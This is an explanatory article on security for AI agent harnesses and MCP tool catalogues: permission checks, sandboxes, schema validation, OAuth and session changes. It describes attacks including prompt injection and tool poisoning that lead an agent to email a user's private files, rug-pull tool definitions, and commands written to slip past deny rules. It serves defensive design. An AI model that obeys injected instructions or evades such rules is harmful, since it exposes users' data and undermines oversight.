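# Security and sandboxing in agent harnesses and the layers that connect agents to tools

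## What an agent harness is and how a tool call works

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file, look up a price or send an email. An agent harness is the software around the model that does these things for it. It builds the text the model reads, carries out the actions requested in the model's output, and applies rules about which actions are allowed. An agent is a language model that a harness runs in a loop, so that it can request an action, read the result, and then request another or stop. The best-known examples are coding assistants that edit a project and run its tests, but customer support agents, web research agents and personal assistants with access to a user's email work the same way.

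Practitioners often write "agent = model + harness". *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses this formula and counts all code and configuration other than the model itself as harness. Other definitions are narrower. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, reserves "harness" for the loop that calls the model and handles its requests. It uses "scaffolding" for the prompts and tool descriptions the model works from, but notes that several products use "harness" for both. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires four things to be present while the task is running: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters the model's input; and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. A bare loop that executes whatever the model outputs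 fails this test, though many people would call it a harness. The broad definition is the useful one for security, because the permissions and passwords are somewhere in the software around the model, whatever each part is called.

A tool is a function that the harness offers the model. Its definition has a name, a description in ordinary language and a typed list of inputs. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives the example of `get_weather`, which "retrieves current weather for the given location" and requires a location, as text, and a unit, which must be Celsius or Fahrenheit. All the definitions available to an agent, from one source or many, make up its tool catalogue.

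The weather service usually belongs to someone else. An integration layer often sits between it and the harness. This software lists the available tools, holds the credentials for each service and forwards the calls. Many integration layers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets separate programs, called MCP servers, offer tools to AI applications. MCP covers only the connection. *Agent harnesses*, a handbook page from the AI infrastructure company Modular, points out that something else still has to run the tools, feed the results back and decide whether to go on.

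### A weather query, step by step

Suppose a user types "What's the weather in Paris?" into an application that offers the model `get_weather`.

The harness first sends the question and the tool definitions to OpenAI's servers, which put the definitions in the system message, the part of the model's input that carries the developer's instructions. The definitions therefore take up room in the input and are billed like any other text, which is one reason OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

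The model then generates its output one text token at a time, where a text token is a word or part of one. *Code Mode*, a post by Varda and Pai from the network company Cloudflare, describes what happens when that output includes a tool call. The model emits a special marker that doesn't correspond to any written text, then a short structured message with the tool's name and inputs (here `get_weather`, "Paris, France" and "celsius"), then a second marker that closes the call. When the software serving the model detects the closing marker, it pauses generation, parses the message and passes it to the application as a separate item in the response. Varda and Pai also call this serving software a harness, which is a narrower use of the word.

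The requested tool has not run yet. The application has only received an object with an identifier, a tool name and some inputs, along with a code indicating that the model stopped to use a tool.

According to Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?*, the harness next checks whether the agent has permission to make a specific call before the call goes out. In practice, the harness may compare the request with a list of rules, show it to a person, or pass it to a second model for review. This step is easy to leave out. OpenAI's guide and *How tool use works*, the equivalent page from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, both describe the tool loop in five steps, and neither includes a permission check. In both, the application runs the request when it arrives. A developer who copies either loop exactly gets a program that does whatever the model requests, within the limits of the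 available tools.

If the check passes, the harness calls the weather service, adding the service's key if one is needed, and receives a reply such as a temperature of 25 and the unit C. The model takes no part in this step. It receives the tool's definition and the result, but never the code behind the tool.

Finally, the harness sends the model a new request. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the new input must contain the whole exchange: the tool definitions, the original question, the model's tool call, and the result, labelled with the identifier of that call. The model then produces either another tool call, which repeats the cycle, or an ordinary sentence such as "The weather in Paris today is 25C." A long coding task repeats this cycle many times, with file edits and shell commands in place of the weather lookup.

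### Who acts, and with whose authority

Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." This distinction seems pedantic for a weather forecast but matters more for another of OpenAI's examples, a tool that issues refunds for lost orders. The model outputs a line of structured text, and the program that reads it can issue the refund because it has access to the shop's payment system.

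An agent therefore acts with the authority of whoever set up the harness or is running it. For a coding agent on a laptop, that is usually the user. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states that the company's coding harness can run any command the user could run from the same terminal. For a hosted agent, it is more often the operator. AWS's *Connect to tools* describes a managed harness in which a developer can store a service's key in a vault and put only a reference to it in the configuration. The harness substitutes the real key when it makes the call. Because the key is never in the model's input, the model cannot reveal it, but it can still request anything the key allows.

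Anthropic's servers run web search and a few other tools. A single request from an application may trigger several searches before any response comes back. The developer's permission check normally receives no information about the searches until they are over, so the developer effectively approves them by enabling the tool.

### Outside text in the model's input

A language model's input is a single sequence of text tokens, which includes the developer's instructions, the tool definitions, the user's question and the weather service's reply. According to Varda and Pai, the model reads a tool result exactly as it reads text from the user, except that the result is surrounded by special markers that a user cannot type. The markers indicate where a passage came from, and developers can train a model to give commands inside them less weight, but this learned tendency can fail. Because the model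 reads instructions and data in one sequence, it lacks the separation that conventional software can enforce by design, such as treating a customer's name as data whatever characters it contains.

The harness's own messages may travel this way too. According to Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, the harness adds reminders to the conversation during a session, for example when a file has changed on disk, and on some models these sit inside a user message between a pair of tags. A user who writes "follow the setup steps in the project's notes" wants the model to take instructions from a file, so having the model ignore every instruction it finds in a file wouldn't help. The model has to judge from the text whether the user would want a particular instruction followed.

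Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. It can arrive in a web page, a file, a tool's result or a tool's description. Researchers call the last of these tool poisoning.

In a chatbot without tools, a successful injection produces a bad answer. An agent's output can start an action, so the damage depends on which tools the agent has. Suppose the weather service's reply contains an instruction to the model in place of the forecast. If `get_weather` is the only tool, the worst likely result is a false forecast and some unnecessary calls. If the agent also has tools that read the user's files and send email, the same instruction could cause it to email private documents from the user's own account, even if the model is no more susceptible to injection.

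### How the parts arrived

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. A developer described a web service in an OpenAPI document, a machine-readable description of the service's operations, inputs and outputs, and ChatGPT could then call it. In June OpenAI added function calling to its API, which let developers send their own typed definitions with any request. Anthropic's *Tool use (function calling)* documentation records a public beta for Claude in April 2024. Each application still needed its own connection to each service, so in November 2024 Anthropic launched MCP, which let one server offer its tools to many applications. Harnesses became products in their own right in 2025, with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The term came into use after the products. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes "harness" as a recent term and cites OpenAI's engineering writing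 about Codex as an example of its use. By 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered a managed harness that developers set up mainly by configuration.

### What three harnesses allow by default

Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file write and shell command. In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace this default with auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator chooses otherwise. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as a reason that users were approving 97% of the prompts, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the order of checks. Claude Code first applies rules written by the user or an administrator. It then allows most read-only actions, and edits to files in the working directory,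 without review. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewing model, called the classifier. By default, the classifier allows actions such as installing the software a project already declares, and blocks actions such as running freshly downloaded code or deploying to production. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Anthropic says that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

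OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's default for local work, in which the agent can read files, make edits and run commands in the current project folder, with network access off. The agent needs approval to edit files elsewhere or run a command that uses the network. The operating system enforces these limits, which form a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, networks and processes a running program can reach. Codex's built-in web search still works with network access off, but by default it uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This reduces the agent's exposure to text that an attacker has just planted, though OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted.

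The AWS harness leaves more to the developer. Every session includes a shell and a tool for viewing, creating and editing files, and the agent may use all of its tools unless the developer sets a list of allowed ones. This is less risky than it would be on someone's laptop because the harness runs on a virtual machine. How much harm a bad command could do there depends on what else the developer has connected.

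The same model would therefore pose a different risk in each of the three. United Nations University concludes that evaluating the model alone is not enough to assess a deployed agent, because the agent also includes its tools, memory and permissions.

### What the model requests and what the software permits

Hostile text does harm through an agent only if the model requests a harmful action and the surrounding software allows it. Whether the model makes the request depends on training and wording, and nobody can determine this by reading the model's code. An engineer can, however, inspect the ordinary software that at least partly determines whether the action is allowed.

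*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) separates the sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, from permissions, which determine what the agent may do within those limits without asking, and observes that the two fail independently. In Codex, the sandbox also covers any programs a command starts, as OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains, so a test script that tries to contact an outside server faces the same network block as the agent. A planted instruction might well lead the model to request an upload. With the default settings, the upload either fails or triggers a prompt to a person, in which case the protection depends on whether the person reads it.

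A tool's design can further limit what the model can do. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in values the program already has. For example, if the customer has picked an order from a menu, the application should supply the order number, and the refund function should not take it as an argument. The advice is meant to improve accuracy, but it also helps security. Text in the conversation can't cause the model to refund a different order, because the tool call has no field for an order number. The model might still refund the selected order when it shouldn't.

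In Claude Code, the two sides can overlap. If a user types "don't push", meaning that the agent should not send its changes to the shared repository, the classifier treats this as a reason to block. But the instruction exists only in the conversation, which the classifier rereads at each check, so it may be lost when the harness summarizes a conversation that has grown too long. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic tells users to write a deny rule, which compares the requested command with a pattern. Later messages can't change whether a command matches, but Anthropic says that in some configurations the model can write a command in a form the rule doesn't match.

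## How tool catalogues are built from MCP servers and OpenAPI documents

A developer can write the definitions for two or three tools by hand. An agent that works with a company's issue tracker, calendar, payment system and database may need hundreds of tools, so its harness usually collects their definitions from other sources. An MCP server sends its tool definitions on request, in a form the harness can use almost directly. Many web services have no MCP server but publish an OpenAPI document, which software can convert into tool definitions.

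MCP has spread quickly. When the project released the current revision of the protocol, dated 2026-07-28, its blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion downloads a month across the main libraries for building clients and servers. The TypeScript and Python libraries had each passed a billion downloads in total. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, put the monthly figure at over 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year, and counted more than 950 servers in Claude's directory. Automated build systems download the same library repeatedly, so the download figures do not measure how many people or companies use MCP.

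### Listing and calling tools through MCP

An MCP client, the harness's connecting component, asks a server for its tools with a request called `tools/list`. For the `get_weather` tool, the reply could look like this in the current format:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [{
      "name": "get_weather",
      "description": "Current weather for one place",
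      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "location": { "type": "string" },
          "unit": { "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"] }
        },
        "required": ["location", "unit"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    }],
    "ttlMs": 60000,
    "cacheScope": "private"
  }
}
```

The `id` pairs the reply with its request, and the two lines at the end control caching. The input schema is written in JSON Schema, a standard language for stating which fields data may have and which values each field accepts. This one accepts an object with exactly two fields. Without the `additionalProperties` line, it would also accept unlisted fields, because JSON Schema permits them by default.

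The harness passes the name, description and schema to the model. If the model requests the tool, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_weather",
    "arguments": { "location": "Paris", "unit": "celsius" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
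    }
  }
}
```

MCP no longer has sessions, so each request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities in `_meta`. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) makes both fields mandatory and requires servers to reject a request without them. The sample call in the release announcement omits both from `_meta`, so a server that follows the specification would reject it.

The server replies with text for the model and, optionally, the same information as structured data. If the call fails in a way the model could correct, such as a departure date in the past, the reply contains an explanation and an error flag, which the client should pass to the model so it can try again.

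The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also allows optional fields, including an output schema and annotations. Annotations are the server's hints about how a tool behaves, such as that it may destroy data. Clients must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), Shi, Fu and colleagues collected the definitions of 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers on GitHub. Every tool had a name, a description and an input schema, but only 234 had an output schema and 325 had annotations.

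Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so two servers connected to the same harness may each offer a tool called `search`. The specification advises harnesses to add a prefix that identifies the server, but not to use the name the server reports for itself, because another server could report the same name. If a harness doesn't distinguish between the two tools, a rule that allows `search` on a trusted server might also allow it on an unknown one.

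### From an OpenAPI operation to a typed function

Petstore is a demonstration web service for an imaginary pet shop, and Executor, an open-source integration layer, uses its OpenAPI document as an example. One of its operations looks up a single pet. Shortened, the entry reads:

```yaml
/pet/{petId}:
  get:
    operationId: getPetById
    parameters:
      - name: petId
        in: path
        required: true
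        schema: { type: integer }
    responses:
      "200":
        content:
          application/json:
            schema: { $ref: "#/components/schemas/Pet" }
```

A converter can turn this into a function with the following type:

```ts
getPetById(input: { petId: number }): Promise<Pet>
```

The operation's identifier becomes the function's name, the parameter becomes its only argument, and the schema of the successful response becomes its return type. The `$ref` line points to the definition of `Pet` elsewhere in the document, an object with a name, photo addresses and a few optional fields. The converter leaves the path and the method, GET, out of the function's type but keeps them for making the request. When the model requests `getPetById` with 42, the converter puts 42 into the path, adds a key if the service needs one, sends a GET request for `/pet/42` to the service's address,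 and returns the response.

The conversion loses some information. TypeScript has no separate integer type, so 2.5 would pass as a `number` unless the converter also checks the original schema. Losing the HTTP method matters more. Petstore also has an operation called `deletePet`, which uses the same path and the same integer with the method DELETE. The two functions look almost alike apart from their names, so the integration layer has to keep track of which one erases a record.

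The document also lists the service's address, which determines where requests go. If a user imports a document from an untrustworthy source, that address might belong to a machine inside the company's network. To guard against this, IBM's agent platform, watsonx Orchestrate, checks the address against a list of permitted destinations when the user imports the tool.

A large service may have hundreds of operations, so converting its whole OpenAPI document can give an agent far more tools than it needs. api-mcp turns each operation in an OpenAPI document into one MCP tool. Its managed configurations start with read-only operations enabled, and the user can enable others individually or by feature. api-mcp also shows a macOS approval prompt before every request that does more than read.

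### Executor: one catalogue for several agents

Someone who uses Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT often has to connect each service three times, pasting in the same keys each time. RhysSullivan gives this as the reason for *Executor*, which keeps one catalogue and offers it to every agent over MCP.

To set up Executor, the user first adds an integration, which can be an MCP server, an OpenAPI document or a GraphQL service. (GraphQL schemas separate queries, which read data, from mutations, which change it.) The user then creates a connection, which is a configured instance of the integration, usually with credentials for an account. One integration can have several connections, such as a work account and a personal one. Finally, the user decides for each tool whether Executor always allows it, asks for approval or blocks it.

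Agents can search the catalogue by intent, read the schema of a promising result and then call that tool, so they don't need to load the whole catalogue. Flavio Copes' *How to connect AI agents to MCP servers and APIs with Executor* demonstrates this with HTTPBin, a public service for testing web requests. Executor also lets agents perform these steps by writing TypeScript.

The documentation for Executor's OpenAPI plugin tells developers to put API keys in a secret store and never in the configuration of a source. Executor reads the key from the store when it sends the request, so the key does not have to appear in the tool's arguments or the model's input. The agent may still be able to obtain the key another way, depending on the installation. For example, one of the stores keeps secrets in a file. If Executor runs on a laptop under the user's account, and the coding agent can run any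 command that the user could, the agent may be able to read that file. Running Executor on another machine, or under an account the agent can't use, gives better protection.

A catalogue with hundreds of tools needs sensible default rules, because few users will set a rule for each one. According to a post signed Rhys on a preview of the project's website, Executor bases its defaults on the difference between GET and DELETE in OpenAPI, the difference between queries and mutations in GraphQL, and an annotation called `destructiveHint` in MCP. Some of these are more reliable than others. Most web services follow the convention that GET only reads data, though a badly designed one may not. An MCP server supplies its own annotations, so a malicious one could label a destructive tool as harmless. And if the survey by Shi and colleagues is representative, more than four in five MCP tools have no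 annotations. A user who adds an unfamiliar MCP server should probably set its rules by hand.

The rules also depend on how a developer uses the software. The plugin's sample code sets requests for user input to "accept-all", which is convenient in a demonstration. Approval requests probably arrive through the same channel, and if so, a program built from this sample would approve its own actions.

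### What a schema check can block

A schema check works best where the set of valid values is small. `getPetById` takes an integer, so hostile text can't put a URL or part of a path in that field. `get_weather` accepts only two units. Software has to check the arguments because a model can generate ones that break the schema. MCP requires servers to validate every input themselves. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, gives the example of a ledger that must never record an illegal transfer. FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, checks the arguments against the published schema before the ledger code runs, and the agent can correct its request if the check fails.

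Many useful tools need a free-text field, where this kind of check does little. One example in the MCP specification is `execute_sql`, a database tool that takes a region and a query, both strings. A query that deletes a table and a query that counts its rows would both pass the check, because both are valid strings.

Shi and colleagues describe a vulnerability in Markdownify, an MCP server with a tool that converts web pages to plain formatted text. The tool's schema required a web address, as a string. The vulnerable version checked only that the address wasn't empty, so someone who could influence the model's request could have the server fetch a page from its own private network. The repair restricted the types of address and rejected private ones, but a user later pointed out that the new check was minimal and could still be bypassed. A stricter schema could have rejected some unsafe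 addresses, but not established where every public-looking address leads.

A valid tool call may still be unauthorized. Suppose a shop's server creates a basket and returns its identifier, which the model then supplies whenever it adds an item. Another customer's basket identifier has the same type, so a type check would accept it too. The MCP specification therefore advises a server that identifies its callers to check on every call whether the caller may use that basket. In its words, "a handle is a name, not a capability", so knowing the identifier should not be enough to gain access.

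Tool descriptions rarely supply what schemas leave out. In the same survey, 65% stated only the tool's basic function, and 7% included a security restriction or warning about misuse. Even a good warning only informs the model, so a server that must not read private addresses needs code that blocks those reads.

### Catalogue changes in the 2026-07-28 revision

The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the changes to tool catalogues as minor, below larger ones such as the removal of sessions. Several of the catalogue changes affect security.

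An input schema can now use the full vocabulary of JSON Schema, including alternatives and conditions. Under the previous revision, it could contain little more than a list of fields, their types and which ones were required. A lookup tool can now require either an identifier or a name, and a payment tool can require an approval number when the amount exceeds a limit. Developers previously had to put rules like these in the description, where the model might ignore them, or in the server's code. *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026) proposed the change mainly for convenience. Its leading example is a weather service that had to wrap a list of hourly forecasts in an unnecessary object to return it as structured data.

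The richer schema language also creates new ways to attack a harness. A JSON Schema can refer to a definition at another web address, which a simple validator would fetch automatically. A malicious tool definition could make the harness request pages inside a company's network, which an outsider can't reach, or download enough data to exhaust its resources. The revision therefore bans automatic fetching. Developers may offer it as an option, but it must be off by default and should be limited to approved hosts. If validation fails because a reference is unresolved, the software should reject the schema, because treating the missing part as permissive would let arguments through unchecked. References within the same document, like the one to `Pet`, still work. McBride and Hungerford also warn that deeply nested alternatives can take a validator a very long time to process, so the specification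 recommends limits on a schema's depth, size or validation time.

A cached tool list can reach users who shouldn't see it. Servers can return different tools to different callers depending on their permissions, so if a gateway stored an administrator's list and sent it to everyone, ordinary users would learn which administrative tools exist. A server now has to state whether different users may share a stored copy (`cacheScope`). Under the Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a gateway may reuse a "private" list only for the same authorization context, so a different access token needs a separate copy. It may give a "public" list to anyone, even if the server required a login to obtain it. The server also has to state how many milliseconds a list is likely to stay current (`ttlMs`). Clients used to learn of changes through notifications, which over the web required a connection that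 stayed open.

*TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) made the sharing scope mandatory because no default would be safe for older servers. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python library marks every result as private and immediately out of date unless the developer changes the settings. Servers still need to check permissions when a call arrives, because a user who can't see a tool in the list may know its name.

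The last of these changes puts the requested method and the tool's name in each web request's headers, the short labelled lines before the body. A gateway can then route, count or block calls to a particular tool without reading the body. However, a caller could put a harmless tool's name in the header, which the gateway checks, and a forbidden tool's name in the body, which the server executes. Any server that processes the body must therefore reject requests in which the two don't match. The Model Context Protocol's *StandardHeaderValidator* does this in the official PHP library. A server can also have clients copy chosen arguments, such as a database's region, into headers. Passwords and personal data should be kept out of these headers, since any intermediary can read and record them.

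The release announcement advertises that gateways can authorize calls directly from the headers. The proposal that introduced the headers, also published by the Model Context Protocol project, is more cautious, because a model or a malicious client may have chosen the values. A gateway can reasonably block every call to `delete_customer` by name if the server behind it enforces the match. But if a header contains a customer number, the gateway or server must still verify from the user's credentials that the user may access that customer. The proposal also advises gateways that apply such rules to reject requests in older protocol versions, which don't require servers to check the match.

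### Definitions that change after approval

MCP lets a server change its tool list at any time so services can add features and correct mistakes, but this also means a tool's definition can change after the user approves it. For example, a server could describe `get_weather` innocently until the user approves it, then add an instruction to the model in the description. Security researchers call this a rug pull. The server's author may have planned it, or someone may have taken over the author's account. Unless the harness compares the two versions, it passes the new description to the model as it did the old one.

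The caching rules don't prevent this. The period in `ttlMs` is an estimate, and a server may change its tools before that period ends. When a client is notified that the tool list has changed, it discards its copy and fetches the new list, but the protocol does not require anyone to review the changes.

The usual response is version pinning, in which approval covers only one exact version, but MCP tool definitions have no version field. A server can report its own version number, but nothing verifies it, and according to the specification it should not be relied on for security decisions. A harness can instead compute a cryptographic hash of each definition, a short value that changes if any character does, and store it with the user's approval. If the hash later changes, the harness disables the tool until someone has reviewed the change. The hash should cover the schemas and annotations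 as well as the main description, because the text that explains individual arguments also reaches the model. Each tool should have its own hash, since the list as a whole can legitimately vary with the caller's permissions.

The ban on fetching external schema references also helps here, because a schema at another address could change while the definition that refers to it and that definition's fingerprint stayed the same. OpenAPI documents have a similar weakness when a harness loads them from the web each time. Executor can also load them from local files, so a user can keep a reviewed copy.

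If a server runs on the user's own machine, the user can also pin the program by installing one exact release instead of the newest. Users cannot do this with a remote server, whose operator can change the code without changing any tool definition. A tool that used to read a calendar could then also send a copy elsewhere, and the fingerprint would still match.

Pinning also adds maintenance work. A pinned program receives no security fixes until someone updates it, and even a spelling correction in a description triggers another review. Claude Code users approved nearly all of their permission prompts, so if a harness asks about every small change, users may soon approve those automatically too. Showing only the changed words would make each review shorter, and a company could assign the reviews to an administrator instead of asking each user.

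## How agents are authorized to use outside services

When an agent requests documents from an outside service, the service has to establish whose documents the agent wants and whether it may see them. The simplest method is to give the agent's software the user's password or an API key, but either one often gives access to the whole account and keeps working until someone changes or cancels it. For remote servers that restrict access, MCP instead recommends OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password.

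### How OAuth works

OAuth involves four parties. The user owns the account. The client is the program that wants access, here the component of the harness that connects to MCP servers. The MCP server holds the data or tools. The authorization server lets the user log in and approve the request, then issues an access token. The client attaches this credential to its later requests. Each access token has one or more scopes, which are labels for kinds of permission, such as `files:read`.

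Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current procedure. Suppose a user connects a harness to an MCP server that stores documents:

1. The client sends a request without an access token. The server refuses it, and its reply gives the scope needed, `files:read`, and the address of a short file about the server.
2. That file names the authorization server. The client fetches the authorization server's own description and records its identifier, called the issuer.
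3. The client generates a random secret and opens the authorization server's login page in the user's browser. The link contains the client's ID, the scope, the MCP server's address and a hash of the secret.
4. The user logs in and approves the request. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It must also supply the original secret, so someone who has intercepted only the code can't use it. This precaution is called PKCE.
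6. The client repeats its first request with the access token attached. The MCP server checks that the access token was meant for this server and covers the operation.

If the agent later tries to edit a document, the server replies that the access token lacks `files:write`, and the client can send the user back to the authorization server to approve the additional scope.

The authorization procedure is optional, so a developer can publish a remote MCP server without authorization. Servers that run on the user's machine and exchange messages directly with the harness take their credentials from the machine's environment settings instead of using the procedure.

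### Five versions of the rules

MCP versions are named by date, and the first, 2024-11-05, had no authorization rules. According to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*, users at that time downloaded MCP servers and ran them locally. A program that a user runs under their own account has little need to check who is calling it, but a server on the web does. Without a common procedure, each web-based server would have needed its own.

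Version 2025-03-26 supplied that procedure. Model Context Protocol (2025) describes it in the change list as a "comprehensive authorization framework" based on OAuth 2.1, the current draft of the OAuth standard. The framework made MCP servers responsible for logging users in and issuing access tokens, which is difficult to do safely and duplicates the login systems that most companies already have.

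Version 2025-06-18 therefore separated the two jobs. A dedicated authorization server now handles the login and issues access tokens, and the MCP server only has to check them, according to Parecki (2025), a co-author of the OAuth 2.1 draft. The same version required clients to name the MCP server for which they want an access token. Model Context Protocol (2025) says this was "to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens" that would work elsewhere. Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it. If a company's authorization server issued one that worked for both the calendar and the payroll system, whoever ran the calendar server could present it to payroll. If the token specifies which server it is for, payroll can refuse it. Clients must always name the destination, but the protection works only if the authorization server supports the feature and the MCP server makes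 the check.

Version 2025-11-25 changed how clients identify themselves. An authorization server must identify the program making a request so that it can show the user the program's name and send the code to the right place. Developers usually register a program with each service in advance, but an MCP client may connect to a server its developer has never heard of. Earlier versions relied on dynamic registration, in which the client registers itself on first contact. If an authorization server didn't support this, Model Context Protocol (2025) required either the developer to build an ID for that server into the client or the user to register the client by hand and enter the details. Dynamic registration is more convenient, but a program can register under another program's name.

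The replacement is a client ID metadata document. The client's ID is now a web address on its developer's domain, where the developer publishes a file with the client's name and the addresses that may receive its codes. Model Context Protocol (2025) requires the authorization server to check the requested return address against this file. An impostor who wanted to receive codes at a different website would have to change the file, which requires control of the domain.

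The method is weaker for desktop programs, which often receive their codes at `localhost`, an address for the user's own machine. Another program on that machine can give the genuine client's ID and wait for the code there, and the approval page will show the genuine client's name. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires authorization servers to display the host name of the return address and recommends an extra warning when it is only `localhost`, but neither measure shows the user which local program is listening.

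Version 2026-07-28 deprecated dynamic registration, but it will remain available for at least twelve months. The version also added the issuer check, which addresses mix-ups between authorization servers, and tied a client's registration credentials to the authorization server that issued them, so a client must register again when it encounters a new one.

Deployed software takes time to adopt new versions. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November 2025 version. A protection in the newest version doesn't help a user whose client or server follows an older one.

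### An MCP proxy as a confused deputy

Many MCP servers connect agents to another company's service. For example, a server might offer tools for reading files that the user keeps with a storage company. The Model Context Protocol project's security guide calls such a server an MCP proxy and describes how it can become a confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

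The storage company identifies the proxy as a single client with a fixed ID, whichever harness is using it. When a user first approves the proxy, the company may store a cookie in the user's browser so that it doesn't have to ask again. An attacker can then register their own client with the proxy and persuade the user to follow a link that starts a new authorization. Because of the cookie, the company skips the approval page. The proxy completes the process and sends its own authorization code to the attacker's client, which can then reach the user's files through the proxy, even though the user approved the proxy only for a different harness.

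The attack works only if the proxy has no approval page of its own. MCP therefore requires such a proxy to ask the user to approve each new client before sending the user on to the storage company. The approval page must show the client's name, the scopes and the address that will receive the credentials, and the proxy must record which clients each user has approved. If the proxy sets the cookie that tracks an approval before the user has approved anything, an attacker can bypass the page.

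Deprecating dynamic registration will make this attack rarer, because the attacker's client has to register with the proxy. Proxies that still support dynamic registration remain exposed.

### Passing an access token on to another service

The proxy's developer could avoid a second login by having the proxy forward the harness's access token to the storage company. MCP forbids this practice, known as token passthrough.

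Passthrough requires the proxy to accept an access token that the authorization server issued for a different service. Someone who has stolen such a token can then use the proxy to extract data. The storage company also loses track of who is calling, since its logs may show the proxy's requests as coming from another program. If the proxy limits how many files an agent can fetch in an hour, a client can avoid the limit by sending the same token directly to the storage company. When several services accept one token without checking which service it was issued for, an attacker who compromises one of them can reach the others.

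A compliant proxy rejects every access token not meant for it. To call the storage company, it obtains a separate access token from that company's authorization server. The proxy may therefore end up storing credentials for many users' accounts, which makes it a more attractive target for attackers.

### Mix-ups between authorization servers

Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* points out that a single MCP client talks to many servers, each of which may use a different authorization server that the client discovers at runtime. Suppose a user has connected a harness to an honest document server and to a hostile server whose operator also runs an authorization server. In a mix-up attack, the operator gets the client to treat the honest authorization server's response as the hostile one's. The client then sends the honest server's authorization code to the operator when it tries to exchange the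 code for an access token.

PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the client sends the attacker the secret along with the code. Naming the destination doesn't help either if the attacker intercepts the request before it reaches the honest authorization server.

The new check compares two issuer identifiers. Before opening the browser, the client records the issuer of the authorization server it intends to use. An authorization server that follows the recommendation includes its own issuer in the response. If the two differ by even one character, the client must stop without sending the code.

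The check has a gap because clients must compare an issuer when they receive one, but authorization servers are only advised to send it. If the issuer is missing, the client rejects the response only when the authorization server has advertised that it always includes one. Otherwise the client proceeds, so the check doesn't protect an honest authorization server that omits its issuer. The Model Context Protocol project, which published the proposal behind the change, chose this compromise because not every authorization server sends the value. It also considered giving each authorization server a separate return address, but client ID metadata documents don't allow that. According to the specification, a future version is expected to make the issuer compulsory.

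### What replaced sessions

Up to version 2025-11-25, an MCP server could give a client a session ID, which the client repeated in a header on every request. The server stored its progress on the user's task under that ID. This complicated running a service on many machines, because each request had to reach the machine that held the session, or all the machines had to share storage. Version 2026-07-28 removed sessions so that any machine can process any request.

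A server that needs to keep state now uses identifiers like the one for the shopping basket, and must check who is presenting them. The security guide also recommends making these identifiers random, letting them expire, and storing the basket under the user's identity from the verified access token. Backslash Security, a security company, notes that the identifier, unlike a session ID, appears in the conversation. A model that has read hostile text could therefore disclose it, which makes the ownership check more important.

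The loss of sessions also changed how a server asks a question in the middle of a task. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, explains that a server could previously send its own request to the client while the original call stayed active. Now the server ends the call by returning its question, and the client makes the call again with the answer. MCP calls this a multi round-trip request. The head of product at Supabase, which hosts databases, told the Model Context Protocol blog that the company's tools could use it to have users confirm a query that would delete data. The server's first reply might look like this:

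```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_delete": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Delete 1,200 rows from orders?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean" } },
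            "required": ["confirm"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "sealed text that only the server can read"
  }
}
```

The client shows the user the question, then repeats the original call under a new `id`, adding the answer and an exact copy of `requestState`. The machine that receives this second call may have no record of the first, so `requestState` has to contain whatever the server needs to continue.

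The client holds `requestState` between the two calls, so a dishonest client could alter it. For example, if the server records there that the user passed a permission check, the client could forge that record and skip the check. The Model Context Protocol rules for multi round-trip requests therefore require servers to treat `requestState` as input controlled by an attacker. If it affects authorization, access to data or the logic of the service, the server must protect its integrity and reject any copy that fails verification. Suggested methods include HMAC, which attaches a code that only someone with the server's secret key can compute, and AEAD, which also encrypts the contents. A server may omit the protection only if the worst result of tampering is a failed request.

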